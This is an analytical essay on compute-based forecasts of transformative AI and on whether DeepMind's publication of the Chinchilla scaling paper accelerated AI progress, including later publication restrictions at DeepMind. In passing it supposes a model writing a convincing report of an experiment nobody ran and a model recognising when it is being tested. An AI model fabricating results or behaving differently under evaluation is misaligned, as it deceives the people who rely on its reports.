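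Even the claim they did make is more convincing for a perfect judge, who would notice any systematic mistake, than for the human judges the compute estimates rely on, who miss most of the evidence. At a slowdown factor of 53, a perfect judge would need only about 106 tokens to identify a model whose text passes as human to human judges for 5,600 tokens. This hardly matters if people are missing odd word choices, but if they are missing subtle errors in the model's argument, a paper it wrote could fool an expert and still be wrong.

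Loss is also an average over tokens, so it may barely change when a single number is wrong, even though that error could ruin a proof or an experiment. And a scientific paper records work that mostly happened outside the text. A model could write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody ran, so the ability to produce such text would not by itself automate science. The method may be more reliable for tasks where the text is the finished product, such as writing software, which can also be tested by running it.

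### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their report, pretraining seemed to account for most of what a model could do. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human feedback. A forecaster could therefore reasonably treat pretraining loss as a measure of the finished model's abilities.

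Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers weakened that connection. It rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them the same way, so a model can become more capable while becoming easier to distinguish from a human. The Direct Approach would still give an upper bound on the compute required, but developers might reach the ability with far less.

Total training compute also became harder to interpret. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's emphasis on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and to market pressure to release the model quickly. A forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute alone would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

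Giving a model more time to think can raise its score without changing its pretraining loss. A given loss therefore corresponds to a range of abilities, depending on how much compute the user pays for.

Loss still matters, as the experiments with chess models showed, but predicting it may be an unnecessary step in predicting test scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. It also extrapolated better than the usual method of predicting loss first and converting that to a score.

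### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model doesn't require deciding what a given loss means. Davidson wrote it at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. In the median simulation, the transition took only three years.

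The speed comes partly from feedback. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains that AI systems start to automate work on chips and software before they can do everything a person can. Their work increases effective compute, which makes the next systems more capable.

The starting estimate for full automation, about 10³⁶ FLOP, came mostly from Bio Anchors. But Davidson treats a better training method as an increase in effective compute, so a discovery like DeepMind's brings full automation forward. The model has no separate limit on training data, so a user could represent a shortage of text only by lowering the rate at which effective compute grows.

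In February 2025, an updated version of the model replaced two of Davidson's main inputs. It raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's data. It also lowered the compute needed for full automation to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This figure came from assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then applying Davidson's estimates of how automation grows with compute.

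| Version | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original model | about 2040 |
| With faster growth only | late 2034 |
| With the lower requirement only | 2032 |
| With both | late 2028 |

After allowing for some slowdown in spending and research, the update's estimate was about 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035. The growth figures are based on a lot of data, but the 2.5% is close to a guess. The update gave a plausible range of 1% to 10%, supported by a few tests of research engineering and interviews with researchers.

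Forecasters who shared this framework still disagreed widely. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, both used compute-centred models. Cotra expected AI to be able to do 99% of remote jobs in 13 years, Kokotajlo in four, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI in 40. Erdil gave a 50% chance that Davidson's model included all or most of what mattered, and expected it to take much longer if the model didn't.

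### From loss to the length of tasks

The 2025 update replaced a requirement based on brains with an estimate of what current systems could already do, following a wider change in forecasting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* goes further by starting its forecast from the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take people.

The Direct Approach also measured length, but as the number of tokens a model could write before someone recognised the text as a machine's. Task-length tests check whether the model finished the job. Researchers test the complete system, so the result includes the effects of reinforcement learning and thinking time, and they don't need to know E. A forecaster still has to decide what length of task would be enough to automate research, much like deciding how long a text must pass as human. Long tasks are also expensive to set and grade, and success on a self-contained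 coding task may not carry over to messier work.

Loss-based scaling laws are still standard for planning training runs. They also affect the newer forecasts indirectly, because those forecasts depend on how fast methods improve, and Ho and colleagues estimated that rate from language models' losses.

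## Did publishing it speed up AI progress?

DeepMind probably helped some of its rivals train better models a few months sooner by publishing the Chinchilla paper. It is much less certain that this also brought transformative AI closer. Other developers would have found the same result eventually, and OpenAI may have been close to it already.

### The case against publication

In a 2023 post that mostly praised DeepMind, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in an aside, "I was sad to see Chinchilla published." Soares thought DeepMind had deliberately avoided hype in recent years, even though this probably hurt its position against other companies. He approved because hype draws in attention and investment, and he expected an AI arms race to kill everyone. He also wanted DeepMind to keep more of its research private and to stop capabilities research until people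 understood alignment much better.

Soares didn't explain how this particular paper did harm, but the argument is easy to fill in:

- The paper gave every developer a gain worth about two to four times its training compute, with no need for new hardware.
- Developers could copy the method cheaply.
- DeepMind's rivals did use it.
- Powerful AI will therefore arrive sooner, which leaves less time for alignment research.

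The result was easy to copy. DeepMind trained over 400 models to find its rule, but rivals needed only the ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They could have guessed this ratio from Chinchilla's size, token count and test scores, so to keep it secret DeepMind would also have had to withhold the size and token count, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4.

Ben Cottier studied how such knowledge spreads in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which covers nine models similar to GPT-3 and draws on exchanges with about 30 experts. Of the things a developer might publish, he ranked insights about methods as potentially the most harmful, ahead of training data, finished models, software tools and training code. His standard example of an important insight was DeepMind's scaling law. He guessed that if respected researchers privately urged the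 leading companies to be more careful, there was a 20% chance (with a 90% range of 1% to 50%) that those companies would publish one fewer insight of that importance each year.

A cheaper method also lets more organisations compete. Cottier found that the cost of compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3. He was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of that kind came from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million in 2020, and that Meta spent only $1.7 million on the final run of OPT-175B, its 2022 replication, partly because chips had improved. He also estimated that DeepMind's recipe would cut the compute for a GPT-3 equivalent about threefold. On Meta's figure, that would bring the final run down to less than $600,000. (Failed attempts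 and preliminary experiments cost several times as much as the final run, and a newcomer would still need people who knew how to train large models.)

### Do small accelerations grow over time?

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued more generally against people who work on alignment also advancing capabilities. They rejected two common excuses: that the work hardly matters because somebody else would soon have done it, and that using up a capability overhang early prevents a nasty surprise later.

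In reply to the first excuse, they argued that research is less efficient than people assume. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that looks obvious afterwards may go unnoticed for a long time. For example, the mistake in OpenAI's advice that Chinchilla corrected lasted two years, although correcting it would have saved developers millions of dollars.

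They also argued that small gains compound. They drew progress as an exponential curve, raised it slightly near the start, and showed the raised curve reaching a dangerous level much earlier.

Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, objected in the comments that the "small" increase in the graph was enormous, worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He thought an effect that large would require a way to get GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's compute. Forethought puts that gap in compute at about 70-fold and *GPT-4 Predictions* puts it at about 200-fold, so Chinchilla's two- to fourfold gain was far short of either.

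Shah also disputed the claim about compounding. If capability C grows exponentially, then

C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt)

where C₀ is today's level and k is the growth rate. A discovery that multiplies C by m brings every later milestone forward by ln(m)/k years. The saving is the same whether the discovery comes early or late. Shah's rule is therefore to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same amount of progress, because that is how much time the discovery saves.

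The Conjecture researchers answered with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20% a year to over $12 billion after ten years. The arithmetic is correct, but everything else is growing too, so the lead increases in dollars but stays the same in months.

Shah's rule depends on exponential growth. Another commenter suggested that early gains might matter more if progress followed a hyperbola, as it could if AI systems increasingly sped up AI research. On such a curve, multiplying capability by m divides the remaining time by m. A 10% improvement would save about 1.8 years if it came 20 years before the end, but less than six months if it came five years before.

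The post's better argument doesn't depend on compounding. If every researcher publishes because one paper makes no difference, the effects of all those papers add up. Many of the methods behind the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured reached developers through publications. A general habit of keeping such results secret could therefore have slowed progress a lot, even if keeping Chinchilla alone secret might have changed little.

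Paul Christiano, whom the post had quoted as an example of both excuses, replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, because it uses up the easiest improvements. For illustration, he supposed that making AI look one year more advanced today brings the final date forward by only half a year. If a year close to the end is twice as useful to safety researchers as a year now, the two effects cancel. Christiano still thought faster progress probably became harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. The Conjecture researchers agreed, though they put the turning point at GPT-2.

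It is unclear whether a large advance really slows later progress. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts reported that a preliminary look at past advances in AI and other technologies had found no sign of such a slowdown.

### Did OpenAI already know?

The harm from publication depends on what rivals already knew. In 2021, months before DeepMind's paper, Sam Altman answered questions at an online meetup for readers of Scott Alexander's blog. According to the list in *GPT-4 Predictions*, he said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use far more compute and perform much better.

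This plan was strange under OpenAI's own scaling law, under which most of any extra compute should go to a larger model, but it makes sense under DeepMind's. The remark puzzled people who discussed it at the time. One thought OpenAI would train a model of GPT-3's size for much longer, but when asked, could not remember whether Altman had said so or it was their own inference. Another doubted this explanation because it went against the known scaling laws.

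There were also other possible reasons for the plan:

- A much larger model would be expensive to run for customers, which is a reason to train a smaller one for longer even if that is not the best use of training compute.
- Altman had talked about future models spending more compute on hard questions.
- One person recalled him saying that GPT-4 would use a different loss function, meaning that OpenAI would train it on a different objective.

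The plan also changed. Altman had said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the finished model accepted images. Erdil's figure of 1.8 trillion parameters would make GPT-4 about ten times the size of GPT-3, though if it is a mixture of experts, as many people believe, it uses far fewer parameters on each token. So the remark is decent evidence that by 2021 OpenAI no longer saw size as a goal in itself, but weak evidence that it had worked out how much text to train on.

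The timing doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI has said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months after DeepMind's paper. A run of that size takes months, so OpenAI must have been choosing the model's size and training data at about the time the paper appeared. It could have reached its own conclusions beforehand or changed its plans late, after reading the paper.

Google evidently had not acted on the result, since it announced the heavily undertrained PaLM within days of DeepMind's paper. Google would have had to commit to PaLM's size well before the paper was finished, and by then it would have been expensive to start again. This is a likelier explanation than the claim on forums that DeepMind kept its finding from Google Brain, the Google laboratory that worked on PaLM. Nobody has given a source for that claim.

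### How long would the secret have lasted?

Cottier tried to answer a similar question about GPT-3. He estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have matched one or the other after about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. His evidence included the one-year gap between GPT-3 and the first announcement of a comparable model, and an account from Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, that GPT-3 had added an "organizational push" for DeepMind to build language models on that scale.

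GPT-3 probably influenced other companies more than Chinchilla did. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020, but had not realized how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. By 2022, every leading developer was already building large models. DeepMind's paper showed them how to use their compute better, which was a smaller change than deciding to build large models at all.

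If unpublished, Chinchilla's result might well have stayed secret for less time than GPT-3's. A developer could find the error by training two models of different sizes with the same compute, which is fairly cheap at small scale. Companies that sold access to their models also had a commercial reason to try smaller ones, and would have noticed how well these did with more text. Researchers could also have taken the result with them when they changed jobs. Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, left DeepMind and co-founded the French AI company Mistral in 2023.

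On the other hand, nobody had published the correction in the two years since Kaplan and colleagues' paper. But Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the error became more expensive with each larger model, so developers had a growing incentive to look for it. A delay of about six months seems a reasonable guess for Chinchilla too, but it could have been as long as 18 months, the top of Cottier's range.

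### How other developers used the paper

The paper had little visible effect on the large models released over the next few months. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. BLOOM, from the international research collaboration BigScience, and GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, came out later. All three have well over 100 billion parameters and were trained on far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. When DeepMind published the paper, Meta had already finished training OPT and BigScience had just begun training BLOOM.

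Meta changed its approach with LLaMA, which it announced in February 2023, eleven months after the Chinchilla paper. Its researchers started from DeepMind's scaling law but trained their smaller models for longer than was compute-optimal, to make them cheaper to run. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is almost the same as Chinchilla. Meta reported that it was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM.

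The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta trained it on 1 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of what GPT-3 took. At two bytes per parameter, it needs 26 gigabytes of memory, compared with 350 for GPT-3. DeepMind's result contributed to these savings, but Meta also used network design improvements that other researchers had published since 2020.

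Meta offered the LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, but about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. People outside the large companies could then adapt a capable model on their own machines. A leaked 175-billion-parameter model would have been far less useful to them, so DeepMind's finding made the leak more consequential. Still, Meta chose how to distribute the models, and DeepMind's paper could not have given outsiders a trained model like LLaMA, which required a great deal of compute to train from scratch.

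The leak probably mattered less to the leading companies. Cottier found that Google and DeepMind gained little when other organisations released models similar to GPT-3, because they had already built better ones. He thought an insight about methods could help even leading developers if it was new to them. This seems to have been true of Google, since it trained PaLM 2, released in May 2023, on far more text relative to its size than PaLM.

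### An estimate of the acceleration

Shah's rule gives a way to turn DeepMind's efficiency gain into time. If a discovery is worth m times the compute, and compute grows g-fold a year, then matching it by growth alone takes

12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months

Physical training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year and effective compute about 10.7-fold, according to the Epoch AI figures that John Crox used to check Bio Anchors. The table shows how long each kind of growth would take to match the gain from DeepMind's discovery, which Cottier estimates was threefold.

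| Gain from DeepMind's recipe | Months of growth in physical compute | Months of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 3-fold | 10 | 5.6 |
| 4-fold | 13 | 7.0 |

The effective compute figures are probably closer to what Shah meant, since the rest of the field would also have kept improving its methods. But they are somewhat too low, because the growth rate already includes gains from discoveries like Chinchilla.

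A threefold gain is thus worth about ten months of growth in physical compute, compared with never having the method. DeepMind's rivals would eventually have found it themselves, so publication accounts for their gain only until the time they would have done so.

Suppose that publication lets a rival reach some level of performance t months after the paper appears. Without the paper, the rival could reach the same level in one of two ways. It could add compute for another ten months, or it could discover the recipe for itself d months after the date of the paper. It would get there by whichever route was quicker, so publication saves it

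the smaller of 10 and d − t months

and nothing at all if t is greater than d. The next table uses Cottier's central estimate of six months for d, along with both ends of his range.

| Rival finds the recipe itself after | Months saved on a level it reaches at once | Reached 3 months after the paper | Reached 6 months after | Reached 12 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
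| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

This simplified illustration borrows Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 and assumes that a developer can use the recipe as soon as it learns of it, although LLaMA took Meta eleven months. It shows that the direct benefit of publication is temporary, which the figure of ten months obscures. Once the rival would have found the recipe anyway, it is exactly where it would have been without publication. If transformative AI was still years away in 2022, publication therefore had no direct effect on its date.

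Publication could still have had a lasting effect through how people used the extra months. Better models might have attracted investors sooner or earned money for more chips. Researchers who didn't have to correct OpenAI's scaling law could move on to the next problem. If a rival gained six months and half of that gain persisted, as in Christiano's illustration, transformative AI would arrive about three months earlier. That seems closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, because few rivals would have gained the full six months and DeepMind had the method whether or not it published. The effect would be smaller still if OpenAI, which went on to build GPT-4, already knew the result.

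The estimate could be too low if the paper caused a change in strategy that would not otherwise have happened, or if progress follows something like the hyperbola above. It also barely accounts for competition. Even if publication hardly changed the final date, it may have reduced DeepMind's lead and given the company less room to slow down for safety.

### What did outsiders gain?

The Chinchilla paper gave people outside the leading companies a formula for predicting what those companies could build. In early 2023, *GPT-4 Predictions* used the paper's tables to estimate that the compute OpenAI probably had would best suit a model of around 200 billion parameters, which agreed with what Altman had said. Forecasters could not have made this estimate if DeepMind had announced only Chinchilla's test scores. Barnett and Besiroglu's forecasts of transformative AI depended on the same formula.

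Publication also allowed Besiroglu and colleagues to find and correct the faulty fit. If the formula had stayed private, the company and anyone who relied on its forecasts might never have learned of the error. Publication helps regulators too, because they can adjust compute thresholds only for improvements they hear about.

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that openness about what AI systems can do reduces risk even if it also speeds up progress. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had asked him to write it while deciding how much of its work to publish. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

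His reasons were mostly about the risk of being surprised by what AI can do. A developer that underestimates its own model will take too few precautions, for example by guarding it poorly against theft or assuming that it can't recognise when it is being tested. Governments also tend to respond to what AI can visibly do. And outsiders learn much more from published tests than the people pushing hardest for progress, who use the models every day and already have a good sense of what they can do.

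That last point counts against the Chinchilla paper. Christiano was referring to test results, accounts of models' strengths and weaknesses, and some details of how people build agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. DeepMind instead published a training recipe, and those best placed to use it had enough compute to train large models. Christiano said improvements in efficiency had been among the main causes of recent progress, and he thought the argument for using up an overhang early was weaker for efficient training than for agents.

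DeepMind could in principle have shared less, for example by announcing, without explaining how, that a given amount of compute could now produce a more capable model. That would have warned forecasters and regulators, but they would have had to take the company's word for it. Rivals would also have learned that there was an improvement to find, and knowing that is often a large part of the work of finding it.

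Any harm from publishing has to be weighed against these benefits, and both are hard to measure. If the paper sped up AI progress by a few months at most, the case for publishing it looks reasonable, since so much of what outsiders know about the pace of AI development rests on scaling laws. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone would consider even a few weeks a serious harm.

### From delays to restrictions

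DeepMind had held back results before. It trained Gopher in December 2020 but did not describe the model publicly until 8 December 2021, when it released the paper alongside one on the ethical and social risks of language models and another on a more efficient network design (DeepMind, 2021). Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have had the Gopher paper ready nine months earlier, and that OpenAI had delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought both delays had significantly slowed the spread of similar models.

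The Chinchilla paper came out less than four months after the Gopher paper. It isn't clear that anyone at DeepMind weighed how publishing Chinchilla would affect the pace of AI. One of the company's safety researchers, answering questions about a different model, said the safety team preferred to work on general publication policy and didn't get involved in each paper.

Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive, both to protect their commercial advantage and to limit misuse. That happened quickly. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training details in March 2023. Anthropic said that year that it rarely published capabilities research, because it wanted to avoid speeding up progress. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in an interview that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

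In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Citing that report, Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that some strategically important papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers found it harder to publish work that might reveal commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

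The motive was mainly commercial. The scientists said the aim was to protect DeepMind's edge over its competitors, which is different from giving alignment researchers more time. Keeping a paper like Chinchilla's private would serve both aims, but they conflict when a paper exposes a flaw in one of Google's own models. Safety researchers would want that paper published, and the new rules reportedly made such work harder to publish.

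Waiting six months would have delayed the Chinchilla paper until September 2022, after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. If OpenAI was relying on the paper, the delay would have made a real difference to one of the most important models of the period. If OpenAI had already worked out the result itself, the delay would mostly have affected Meta and others further behind.

The rules also have drawbacks. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, complained in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that researchers in many industries would lose access to DeepMind's work. For example, she doubted that DeepMind would release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new policy. AlphaFold is a poor comparison with Chinchilla, though, because it gave biologists a tool,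 whereas DeepMind's scaling law was mainly useful for building larger language models.

By 2026 there were signs that DeepMind was also finding it harder to keep its researchers. Nolan reported an analysis by the company Zeki Data of nearly 21,000 technical staff at ten AI companies. It found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Oriol Vinyals, who also co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, was among those who left in August 2026.

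Zeki Data's founder pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers suggested that the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do open-ended science. The timing alone isn't enough to establish that the rules had this effect. Current and former staff also told Nolan about large pay offers from rivals, valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. DeepMind also turned towards commercial products over the same period.

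If the rules did drive some people away, they partly defeated their own purpose, because those who left took what they knew about DeepMind's methods with them. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.
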